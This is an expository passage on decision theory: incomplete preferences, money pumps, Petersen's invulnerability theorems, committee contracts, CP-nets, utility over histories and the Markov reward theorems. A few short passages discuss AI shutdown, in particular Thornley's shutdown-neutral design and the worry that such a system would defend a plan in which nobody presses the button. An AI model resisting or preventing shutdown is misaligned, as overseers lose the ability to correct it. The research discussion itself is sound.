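Other agents might accept swaps between unranked options, and this exposes them to a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested and Gustafsson later discussed. Suppose someone owns the Fabergé egg and has no preference between the egg and the album, even if the egg comes with a dollar less:

1. A dealer offers the album in exchange for the egg. The owner has no preference, and may accept.
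2. The dealer offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Again the owner has no preference, and may accept.

The owner now has the egg and a dollar less, and could have avoided the loss by refusing both offers. Knowing about both offers in advance is not enough to protect them, because neither swap goes against their preferences.

The egg owner's preferences don't require them to accept either swap, though. The recruit with cyclic preferences preferred each new contract to the last, while the egg owner only lacks a reason to refuse. Wentworth's pizza agent would refuse the first swap and lose nothing. But its policy of refusing all swaps between unranked options can also miss a gain. Suppose someone has the egg without the extra dollar, and knows that the dealer will offer the album for the egg, and then the egg and a dollar for the album. Under this policy, they would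 refuse the first swap and miss a free dollar.

Thornley answers the money pump with a rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An owner who swaps the egg for the album has turned down the egg, so the rule forbids them to pay a dollar to swap back, which would leave them worse off than if they had kept the egg. They can still end up with either the egg or the album.

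A rule like this would be unattractive if it sometimes made agents act against their preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will face, and that it can work out what it would choose later. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw that both options were worse than X would have taken X.

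If the agent lacks that foresight, Thornley attributes any loss to its ignorance or poor reasoning rather than its preferences. This is a fair defence of the preferences, but it is less useful for predicting how an agent with limited foresight would behave.

The rule does violate Gustafsson's premise of Decision-Tree Separability, that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach. At the second offer, the former owner of the egg faces the same options as someone who has only ever owned the album, yet the rule may allow a choice to one of them and forbid it to the other. Rejecting the premise is easier here than in the argument for independence, because the owner of the album only has to choose between two options that they don't rank, while McClennen's resolute player had to turn down a million dollars that they preferred at the time.

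### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses and never pass up sure gains. The proofs use a rule for choosing among whole plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent identifies which of the plans still available are acceptable given its preferences. It may follow any of these that wasn't strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point.

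The owner of the egg starts with three plans: keep the egg, swap it for the album, or swap twice and get the egg back with a dollar less. Swapping twice is strictly worse than keeping the egg, so the owner may follow either of the other plans. After one swap, keeping the album and taking back the egg with a dollar less both look acceptable, but the second part of the rule excludes taking back the egg. In the mirror-image case, the owner starts with the egg and a dollar less. Keeping the egg is then strictly worse than swapping twice, so the rule excludes keeping it and the owner doesn't miss out on the dollar.

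Petersen adapts a procedure from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) to decide which plans are acceptable. The agent eliminates every option it ranks below another, then every remaining option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats until it can eliminate no more. Bradley argues that rationality doesn't require completeness or transitivity, only Suzumura consistency, which means that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. Petersen's main theorems require only this weaker condition.

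The theorems cover finite decision trees and agents whose preferences stay fixed. In trees without chance events, an agent that follows the rule can reach all the outcomes that were acceptable at the start, and no others. The guarantee against dominated plans extends to trees with chance events, as long as the probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent reasons backwards from the end, the guarantee holds even without that restriction. The second part of the rule is essential because, as Petersen shows, backward reasoning with Bradley's original procedure can still lead to a dominated outcome.

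These results refute the claim that every agent with incomplete preferences must follow dominated strategies. They don't show that evolution or training would produce an agent that follows the rule.

### Whether the rule completes the preferences

An agent that follows such a rule may come to act as though it had no gaps. Once the egg's owner has turned it down, they will always keep the album when offered the egg with a dollar less, just as they would if they preferred the album. Each refusal can exclude more options. Under Thornley's rule, the gaps disappear from behaviour once the agent has turned down something better than at least one option in every unranked pair. Petersen calls this loss of acceptable options through repeated choice "trammelling".

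Petersen argues that, for an agent that knows its decision tree, the worry rests on confusing what the agent does with what its preferences require. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water might set off towards the hay. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but the mule's preferences would equally have allowed it to go to the water.

Wentworth replied in the discussion below Petersen's article that this "frontloads all the trammelling". The agent picks a plan at the start, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. A standard mathematical result supports this description. If an agent can also randomise among its plans, any undominated plan maximises some weighted average of the agent's utility functions. A school leaver who turns down medicine with the bonus and goes into music acts as though the second function had at least 5/8 of the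 weight.

Petersen answers that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same choice again. Suppose it has gaps between B and both A and A+, and picks B from the three. This can't reveal a strict preference for B over A+, because the agent may pick A+ next time. It can't reveal indifference between the two either. The agent prefers A+ to A, so if it were indifferent between B and A+, it would prefer B to A, yet it may pick A when only A and B are available. The choices an agent actually makes can therefore fit a complete ranking even though its willingness to choose differently does not.

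Thornley has proposed designing AI systems with gaps in their preferences, so that they don't rank outcomes in which people shut them down at different times and have no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. Wentworth worried that a system following Petersen's rule for choosing with such gaps would settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then actively defend that plan. Petersen agreed that the rule alone doesn't prevent this, and relied on further requirements in Thornley's proposal to do so.

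The mule's defence is harder to use when options appear that the agent had never considered, because its original plan can't have included them. Petersen proves that trammelling doesn't occur if the new options are only new routes to old outcomes. Some trammelling is possible when new outcomes appear, but Petersen puts a limit on it. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes, such as careers in medicine and careers in music, and the agent ranks every pair within a class but no pair across classes. Then the choice among the best outcomes of the different classes always remains open.

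This limit assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps don't satisfy that condition. For example, the agent can compare the egg with ten million dollars to both the plain egg and the album, but it can't compare the plain egg to the album. A more general result doesn't need the condition. If preferences are transitive, the choice stays open among outcomes that the agent can't rank against each other, as long as it ranks no other outcome above any of them. Neither result covers chance events.

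### Contracts between committee members

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind about the pizza committee. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI safety, had argued that the members would do better to strike deals, and that the deals would remove the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell present this argument with themselves as the committee and five pizzas, which have these utilities for each of them:

| Member | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
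|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David get a few chances, say three, to exchange their current pizza for a random one, and either can veto. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Treating the gaps as ties wouldn't give the committee a utility function, since mushroom and pepperoni would both have to equal anchovy even though the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call gaps with this structure, which the small-improvement test also detects, strongly incomplete.

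Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 2 and John loses 1 from each swap of the first kind. John gains 2 and David loses 1 from each swap of the second kind. If both kinds happen equally often, each man gains a net 1 for every pair of swaps. The committee now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

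If one kind of swap is possible more often than the other, the contract could leave John or David worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the promises random. Suppose John's promise would turn mushroom into anchovy on one evening in ten, while David's would turn anchovy into pepperoni on two evenings in ten. If John's promise always applies and a coin toss decides whether David's does, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same. On average, one evening in ten changes from mushroom to pepperoni, and each man gains 0.1 per evening. In their model, some pair of probabilities always keeps the expected number of anchovy pizzas the same, because that number rises continuously with the probability that John's promise applies and falls continuously with the probability that David's does.

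Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them can commit itself to more complete ones and do better by its original preferences. A utility function can represent any remaining gaps as ties. If this is right, it is a problem for Thornley's proposal, because a capable system would have a reason to remove the gaps that were supposed to keep it safe. It also raises a question for economists, most of whom, they say, deny that a single utility function describes a typical market. Anyone who could arrange the missing contracts should be able to collect part of the gains, so if the gaps persist, the contracts may be too costly to write or enforce.

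Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and they list several problems with it. John and David ignore the future when they vote on each swap but plan carefully when they sign the contract. This could make sense if a designer, evolution or training shaped the preferences in advance. It makes less sense for one agent deciding for itself, which might accept a worse pizza now in the hope of exchanging it for a better one later. The two men must also agree about which offers to expect, although if they disagreed they might still reach a deal using bets or insurance.

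Petersen denies that the committee's losses show a fault in incomplete preferences. An agent that looked ahead could accept anchovy in order to reach pepperoni. It would need no contract and wouldn't be acting against its preferences, since it doesn't rank anchovy below mushroom. Both sides therefore largely agree that a capable agent would avoid being stuck with mushroom, but they disagree about whether such an agent has completed its preferences or has only picked one of several acceptable plans.

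### Foresight, memory and the trades on offer

The arguments reach different conclusions partly because they assume different things about the agent and its situation.

| Argument | Foresight | Memory | Trades on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money pump for completeness | Knows both offers | Past options don't restrict later choices | Two swaps, each between unranked options |
| Wentworth's first committee | None | Only what it has now | Swaps for its current pizza |
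| Thornley's rule | Knows all the trades and predicts its own choices | Every option it has turned down | Any known sequence |
| Petersen's main theorems | Knows the decision tree, including any chances | Which plans were worse earlier | Any finite tree |
| Wentworth and Lorell's contracts | None when voting; shared forecasts when signing | The contract binds later votes | Random offers to replace the current pizza |

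Memory matters most for Thornley's rule, because an owner who forgets having had the egg could swap the album for it and lose the dollar. Following a plan made at the start would also protect the owner, but only if they remember the plan.

The contracts also work only if John and David keep them. Accepting an offer to exchange mushroom for anchovy would leave John worse off by 1, so he would veto it if he could. If John and David are separate people, someone has to enforce the promise. If they are only a way of describing a single agent, that agent has no preference between the two pizzas and can keep the promise without acting against its preferences.

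## Preferences that depend on circumstances and on the past

An agent can rank every pair of options and still prefer an apple to an orange on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday. A utility function can easily represent a preference that depends on the weather, as with the walker's umbrella, but a preference that depends on something that happened last week is harder to represent.

Some conditional preferences depend on present circumstances. For example, a person might want apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends. Others depend on past experience, as when the same person might want an orange only after eating apples all week. In both cases, the person has a definite ranking of the fruits every day. The past also influenced the agent that wouldn't swap its pepperoni pizza for mushroom, but that agent had no ranking of the two toppings.

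People also have preferences that depend on what they would come to believe. Someone might want to accept a philosophical position if they heard a convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if pursuing it led to disaster. These are meta-preferences, or preferences about which beliefs and preferences to have. People don't always want to base their beliefs on good reasons. A person might want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but to drop it if most of their friends did.

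Whether a preference counts as conditional depends partly on wording. A person who loves chocolate could equally say that they love whatever is delicious and find chocolate delicious. But the condition matters to anyone who tries to learn people's preferences by asking. Someone who wants an apple today and will want an orange tomorrow may wrongly predict that they will want another apple. If they also want to be given whatever suits their tastes at the time, then they already prefer to be given the orange tomorrow, but nobody could work that out from their prediction.

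### Apples and oranges over two days

Suppose that each day a person wants whichever fruit they didn't eat the day before. Over two days, with no fruit beforehand, they prefer an apple one day and an orange the other, in either order, to two apples or two oranges.

No fixed value for each fruit can produce this ranking. If an apple is worth a and an orange is worth o, the uniform sequences are worth 2a and 2o. Each mixed sequence is worth a + o, the average of 2a and 2o. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so the uniform sequences can't both be worth less than the mixed ones.

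Giving the fruits different values on different days doesn't capture the preference for variety. Let an apple be worth a₁ on the first day and a₂ on the second, and an orange o₁ and o₂. The two mixed sequences are then worth a₁ + o₂ and o₁ + a₂, which add up to a₁ + a₂ + o₁ + o₂. The two uniform sequences have the same total, so the mixed sequences can't both be worth more than both uniform ones. Discounting the second day is a special case, so no discount factor solves the problem.

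A reward for switching does solve it, provided that the state includes yesterday's fruit. The person gets 1 for eating a different fruit from yesterday's and 0 otherwise, with 0 on the first day:

| Sequence | Apple worth 3, orange worth 1 | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, apple | 6 | 0 |
| Apple, orange | 4 | 1 |
| Orange, apple | 4 | 1 |
| Orange, orange | 2 | 0 |

The reward now depends only on the current state and action, as in an ordinary MDP. With the smaller state, the person's preferences would violate the memorylessness axiom, which some theorems about reward assume.

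Preferences that depend on more of the past usually need a larger state, though often not a full record. For someone who wants an orange only after seven days of apples, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible records of apples and oranges over the past week. But the designer only needs to track how many days in a row the person has eaten apples, from 0 to 7, so eight states are enough.

### When values can be added

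In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu found the general condition for adding values. *Separability*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, explains it using a tenant who cares about the size, location and price of a flat. The tenant's preferences are strongly separable if features that two flats share never affect which one the tenant prefers. Suppose the tenant prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. The shared price affects the ranking, so these preferences aren't strongly separable.

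Debreu proved, in essence, that complete and transitive preferences over at least three features can be represented as a sum of separate values, one for each feature, exactly when they are strongly separable. Two features require a different condition. Strongly separable preferences are much easier to write down. Someone who cares about ten independent yes-or-no questions may need a different value for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. If the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its answers, 20 numbers are enough, one for each answer to each question.

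The features can also be events on successive days. The fruit eater's preferences aren't separable, because the fruit they prefer on Tuesday depends on which one they ate on Monday. The same is true of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Neither person is obviously irrational, so it's implausible that rationality requires preferences to be separable over time.

Alternatively, the chapter suggests that the wine drinker may have a further basic desire, for variety, that a list of what they drink each day leaves out. If we add a value for variety to the sum, as the switching reward does for fruit, the sum can represent the preferences again. However, if we treat every failure of separability as a sign that the list is incomplete, no preferences could count against the claim that values add up.

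### Conditional preference networks

People find it hard to put numbers on combinations of features, but they can often say what they prefer in given circumstances. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) builds a method on statements such as "with fish soup, I prefer white wine to red". Each statement compares two values of one feature with everything else held fixed. For each feature, the person first says which other features affect their preference about it, then ranks its values in each relevant circumstance. These answers form a conditional preference network, or CP-net, a diagram that shows which features affect preferences about others and includes a preference table for each feature.

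In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, whatever the wine. The diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements rank all four dinners, from best to worst:

1. Fish soup with white wine
2. Fish soup with red wine
3. Vegetable soup with red wine
4. Vegetable soup with white wine

The preferences about wine rank the meals that have the same soup. Fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with red wine because only the soup differs. The preferred soup with the wrong wine is therefore better than the other soup with the right wine, so the diner's statements imply that soup matters more than wine, though the diner never said so.

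Adding a main course makes the ranking incomplete. The diner prefers meat to fish, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish, to avoid having two fish courses. The wine still depends on the soup. The eight possible dinners make 28 pairs, and these preferences rank every pair except meat with vegetable soup and white wine versus fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner has the better main course, but the fish dinner has the right soup for its main course and the right wine for its soup, and the meat dinner has neither.

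Such gaps also arise when preferences about one feature don't depend on the others. If someone says they always prefer cake to fruit salad and coffee to tea, then cake with coffee is best and fruit salad with tea is worst. But we can't tell how they rank cake with tea against fruit salad with coffee, because they haven't said whether the dessert or the drink matters more to them.

Boutilier and colleagues infer a preference only when every complete ranking that fits the statements agrees on it. The rule resembles the unanimity condition of Dubra and colleagues, but an unranked pair here doesn't necessarily mean a gap in the person's preferences, as it did for the school leaver who couldn't rank medicine and music. The diner may have a clear preference between the meat dinner and the fish dinner without having mentioned it.

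The fruit eater shows another limit of the method. Suppose they don't mind which fruit they have on Monday, and on Tuesday want whichever they didn't have on Monday. A CP-net represents not minding about Monday as indifference between any two sequences that differ only in Monday's fruit. Apple then orange is better than two apples, which would be as good as orange then apple. Orange then apple is better than two oranges, which would be as good as apple then orange. So apple then orange would be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues describe this problem using abstract variables, and suggest either merging the two variables into one or letting each depend on the other. Merging them here means asking the person to rank whole sequences of fruit.

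With a CP-net, finding the best outcome is much easier than comparing two given outcomes. To find the best dinner, a program sets each feature to its preferred value in turn, starting with those that don't depend on any others. If the links don't form a loop, this takes time proportional to the number of features. But *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that deciding whether one given outcome is better than another is NP-hard even without loops, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. CP-nets also leave out chance and sequences of decisions, so they can't replace a utility function for an agent that has to weigh risks over time.

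### Whole histories as outcomes

A utility function can represent any dependence on the past if its outcomes are whole histories. Each sequence of fruit then has its own value, which need not be the sum of daily values. The difficulty is the number of values, since k options a day for n days give kⁿ histories. Two fruits over a week give 128 histories, while ten dishes over 30 days give 10³⁰. If the reward for each day depends only on that day's dish and the previous day's, ten dishes require at most 100 values.

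Some goals seem to be about histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at a single moment might not show whether the author had succeeded, because records of earlier readers could be lost or false. In another of Ngo's examples, which comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, a musician wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Adding the musician's memories to the state wouldn't help, since those memories could be false. Machina's mother, who wants her children to have had a fair draw, also cares about how an outcome came about.

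### The charge of triviality

Utility functions over histories are so flexible that they may explain nothing. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. For any policy that gives one definite action in each situation, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent always follows the policy, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest utility available.

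It matters that the utility is assigned to the complete history rather than to each step. Suppose the agent instead gets 1 for each step at which it follows the policy, and the policy is to shut down immediately but to keep running after any delay. Shutting down immediately earns 1 in total. Delaying earns 0 for the first step but 1 for every step after that, so the agent would do better by disobeying once. If the agent can't affect how long it runs, assigning utility to each step also works.

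Grace illustrates Shah's point with a creature that only twitches. Its behaviour is consistent with maximising the expected value of a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest. So we can't predict anything a system will do if we know only that it maximises some utility function over histories. The axioms of expected utility theory therefore can't establish by themselves that advanced AI systems will have goals, though the argument doesn't show that they will lack them.

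The charge also affects the earlier example of an agent that spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up where it began. As Ngo points out, if outcomes are histories, the agent may like going round in circles. Defining utility over snapshots of the world rather than histories doesn't solve this, because the agent never returns to quite the same state. It is slightly older, may be sunburnt, and remembers the journey. If such details can matter, no series of actual choices can prove that its preferences are cyclic. Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident in his definitions of coherence for snapshots and histories, though he still stood by the broad argument.

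Philosophers had already met the problem in simpler choices. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle. But whenever someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A in the same way, into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". If this is always allowed, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

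### Limiting which differences count

Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, which is the rule Gustafsson applied to the recruit. Maurice passes this test if avoiding the mountains really is cowardly, because cowardice makes staying at home worse.

Filipović argues that the rule doesn't give clear answers. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would feel silly turning down mountaineering and then watching a documentary about mountains at home. To decide whether this feeling makes the outcomes different, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse, and to know that, we have to know whether Maurice may rationally treat the outcomes as different. If feelings counted in general, the rule would allow preferences that look plainly irrational. For example, an investor called Herb wants only the highest return,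 but he hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault. His preferences among the three companies form a cycle, and he could use his feelings to explain it away.

Other proposals try to avoid judging what is worth caring about. The philosopher James Dreier would consider preferences that Maurice could never act on, such as whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home when the alternative was Rome. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes from the start that the description of a choice includes everything the agent cares about. Filipović finds that these attempts, like Broome's, either permit too much or lack a justification. He suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that rationality requires transitivity only in some areas of life.

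Even if Broome's rule could be made precise, it would be of limited use for predicting behaviour. It might imply that valuing round trips for their own sake is irrational, but an agent could still value them that way.

### Requiring a simple function

Predicting an agent's behaviour requires a utility function that is simpler than the behaviour it explains, but not a rule about what is rational to care about. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is sound, but focuses on when it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser. Shah's function is a poor model because writing it down requires already knowing the whole policy.

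Suppose we watch someone alternate apples and oranges for 30 days. There are over a billion possible sequences, and a function that gives 1 to the one we saw and 0 to the rest fits perfectly. So does the switching reward, which needs only four numbers, one for each combination of yesterday's fruit and today's. Suppose instead that the shop had run out of oranges on the twelfth day, and the person had to eat a second apple in a row. The switching reward predicts an orange on the thirteenth day, but the other function gives 0 to every sequence still possible, so it can't predict which fruit the person will choose.

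A useful utility function has to be simple and also exclude most of the things the agent could have done. The simplest function gives every history the same utility, so every behaviour maximises it. How simple a function looks depends partly on the language used to describe it, and a goal that is natural for an AI system might take a long time to state in human terms.

### Choosing the features in advance

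We can also decide beforehand which features of the world the utility function may depend on. If only location and money count, the taxi passenger has clearly wasted $150. Ngo considers a restriction of this kind, to features that humans consider important, and finds that the usual arguments for coherence no longer support the claim, because they don't imply that an agent will care about the features we choose. A restriction to features of single moments would also exclude the goal of the author who wants a reader every year. Ngo prefers to ask how goal-directed a system is. He admits that this notion is subjective, but it doesn't exclude any of the goals people have.

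For an AI system, training might determine the relevant features. If developers reward a system only for the state of the world at the end of a task, going in circles wastes time and money that it could have used to score higher, so training will tend to remove the habit. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about final states relies on a similar restriction. But the prediction depends on what developers reward and on how closely the system's preferences come to match it. If developers rewarded the system for each taxi ride, for example, it would learn to travel in circles.

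## When preferences over histories reduce to a reward at each step

Reinforcement learning agents maximise a sum of rewards. Each reward is normally Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. Preferences that satisfy the four axioms must meet further conditions before a sum of Markov rewards can represent them.

### A reward that needs the whole past

The four axioms alone already provide a kind of reward. Write h·t for the history h followed by one more step t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for that step as the change in utility:

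r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If the empty history has a utility of 0, the rewards along any history add up to its utility, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. On this reading, the reward hypothesis holds trivially for any agent that satisfies the axioms.

The drawback is that the reward depends on h. Suppose the musician who wants to play a song perfectly is playing one with three notes. If a perfect performance has a utility of 1 and everything else has 0, a correct third note earns 1 when the first two were correct and 0 otherwise. Whoever gives the reward therefore has to remember the whole performance. Over a long history this can take more memory than any real agent or observer has, and each history still needs its own number.

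### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add conditions one at a time and show how each affects the utility function. Their running example has two stages, with two options at each. It could describe a walker who goes from home to a bridge, through the park or along the road, and then from the bridge to a café or a library. The walker prefers the park to the road and the café to the library.

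The four axioms allow the walker to prefer the café after the park but the library after the road. At the bridge, this walker would have to remember the route before choosing where to go. The memorylessness axiom excludes such preferences. For any history τ that ends in a state s, and any lotteries L and M over what follows from s,

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M.

Call a step from one state to another by way of an action a transition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) for which

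u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

Here t·τ is the history that begins with t and continues with τ, and the empty history has a utility of 0. Specifying the utility function this way takes two numbers for each transition instead of one for each history.

The proof uses the fact that if two expected-utility functions represent the same preferences, one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant. Fix a transition t, and give every lottery L over what comes next two scores: u(L), its utility alone, and u(t·L), its utility with t in front. By memorylessness, both scores put the lotteries in the same order. Both are also expected utilities, so u(t·L) = m(t)u(L) + r(t), where m(t) is positive. Conversely, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes an order, so any utility function of this form satisfies memorylessness.

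The multiplier allows some surprising preferences. Suppose the café is worth 2 and the library 1. The park has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the road has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 2. Going through the park to the café is worth 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.2, while taking the road to the library is worth 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The walker prefers the park alone to the road alone, and the café to the library by either route, but prefers taking the road to the library over going through the park to the café.

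The fruit eater violates memorylessness if the state leaves out yesterday's fruit. They prefer an orange after an apple, which requires r(orange) > r(apple) whatever the multipliers, but they prefer an apple after an orange, which requires r(apple) > r(orange). If the state records yesterday's fruit, the two comparisons start from different states, and the axiom no longer requires them to agree.

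### From multipliers to a plain sum

To remove the multipliers, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two histories that end in the state where L and M begin, and let N and K be any other lotteries. Then

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. If N and K were identical, independence would let us drop them, and the axiom would only require the agent to rank L and M the same way after either history. When N and K differ, the agent may be weighing the advantage of L over M against the advantage of K over N. The past must therefore make no difference to how much better L is, as well as to whether it is better.

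A short argument shows that every multiplier can then be 1. An even chance of τ or of stopping is as good as an even chance of stopping or of τ, since these are the same lottery. Additivity lets us put a transition t in front of the first branch on each side. So an even chance of t·τ or of stopping is as good as an even chance of t or of τ. In utilities,

r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ),

and m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) isn't 0. If every possible continuation has a utility of 0, the multiplier makes no difference and can be 1 as well. The utility of a history is now the sum of its rewards, and the walker has to prefer the park and the café to the road and the library.

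This resembles Debreu's result about adding up the values of a flat's features. However, his theorem assumes that any value of one feature can occur with any value of another. Transitions don't combine so freely, because each has to start in the state where the last one ended, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed a stronger condition. They admit that additivity is hard to interpret, and suggest instead checking one of its consequences, that the agent can optimise each part of a history separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed.

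The plain sum has no discount factor, but a chance that the process ends can play the same role. If there is a 10% chance of ending after each step, a reward two steps later has an 81% chance of arriving, so it is weighted by 0.81, as it would be with γ = 0.9.

The last of their conditions, path-obliviousness, suits goals like winning at chess, where only the result matters, but not figure skating, where the whole performance counts. The agent must not care how it gets from one state to another. Provided that some state leads to all the others, the utility of any history from s to s′ is then

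φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ, the potential, assigns one number to each state. Height works the same way, since a climber's gain depends only on where the climb starts and ends. The walker would have to be indifferent between the park and the road, and nobody with such preferences could value a round trip for its own sake.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a history | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
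| None | Any number | One per history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | Two per transition |
| Additivity | Sum of r(t) | One per transition |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(s′) − φ(s) | One per state |

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues have a single axiom that covers both discounted and undiscounted sums. They derive it from a way of stating how strong one preference is relative to another without mentioning utilities. Suppose the agent prefers A to B by α times as much as it prefers C to D:

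u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D))

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + α gives

[1/(1 + α)]u(A) + [α/(1 + α)]u(D) = [1/(1 + α)]u(B) + [α/(1 + α)]u(C).

The two weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The claim about the ratio of two preferences is now a claim that the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries.

Now take any lotteries A and B over histories, and put the same transition t in front of both. Suppose this multiplies the difference between them by γ(t):

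u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B))

The same steps turn this equation into the temporal γ-indifference axiom. For all A, B and t,

[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A,

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1.

When γ(t) = 1, all the weights are one half. Suppose a concertgoer has an even chance of hearing a great concert or a dull one, and must choose which of the two would come after an hour of speeches. Either way, they have a 50% chance of hearing the speeches. If γ(t) = 1, they don't mind which concert is delayed, however much better one is than the other. If γ(t) is less than 1, they would rather have the speeches before the dull concert, because a delay takes more value away from the great one.

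### The Markov Reward Theorem

According to the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues, a preference relation satisfies the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the expected value of u represents the preferences. To get this formula from the axiom, let A be any history h and let B be the empty history. Then u(B) = 0 and t·B is just t. Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) leaves u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so the reward for a transition is its utility on its own.

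The formula is almost the one that memorylessness gives, except that γ(t), unlike the multiplier, can be 0 and cannot exceed 1. A γ(t) of 0 makes everything after t irrelevant, so it can mark the end of an episode. If γ(t) = 1 for every transition, the axiom is equivalent to additivity. The standard return in reinforcement learning requires γ(t) to be the same for every transition, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

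The rewards are unique except that they can all be multiplied by the same positive number. Nothing can be added to them, as the maze example showed. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from the preferences, using break-even probabilities like those for the three holidays. It needs to know how the agent ranks each transition once and twice in a row. If a transition has a utility of 4 once and 6 twice in a row, its discount γ(t) satisfies 6 = 4 + 4γ(t), so γ(t) = 0.5.

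The preferences in the theorem may be a designer's rather than the learning agent's, in which case the histories consist of what the designer observes. If those observations include a running record of the musician's mistakes, the designer can reward the last note correctly using only the latest observation, even if the musician has forgotten the earlier notes.

The theorem is about ranking histories, but a designer has to compare policies, which may go on producing rewards forever. Bowling and colleagues consider one policy at least as good as another if the lottery over histories it produces is at least as good at every history length from some point onwards. This can leave some policies unranked. Suppose one policy's total reward alternates forever between 1 and 0 while another's stays at 0.5. Neither policy stays ahead, so the agent can't rank them, even though its preferences over histories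 are complete. Abel and Ho call this a natural way to compare policies, but only one of several.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that without continuity, the other three axioms and temporal γ-indifference give each step a list of rewards in order of priority. The agent compares totals for the first reward and looks at the second only to break a tie. For someone who refuses any risk of death for $10, survival would come first and money second. If memorylessness replaces temporal γ-indifference, the multiplier becomes a matrix.

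### A cliff walk that no fixed discount factor fits

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows why the discount may have to vary. In its example, an agent walks forever along the side of a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Walking forever has a utility of 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path and 100 on the low path.

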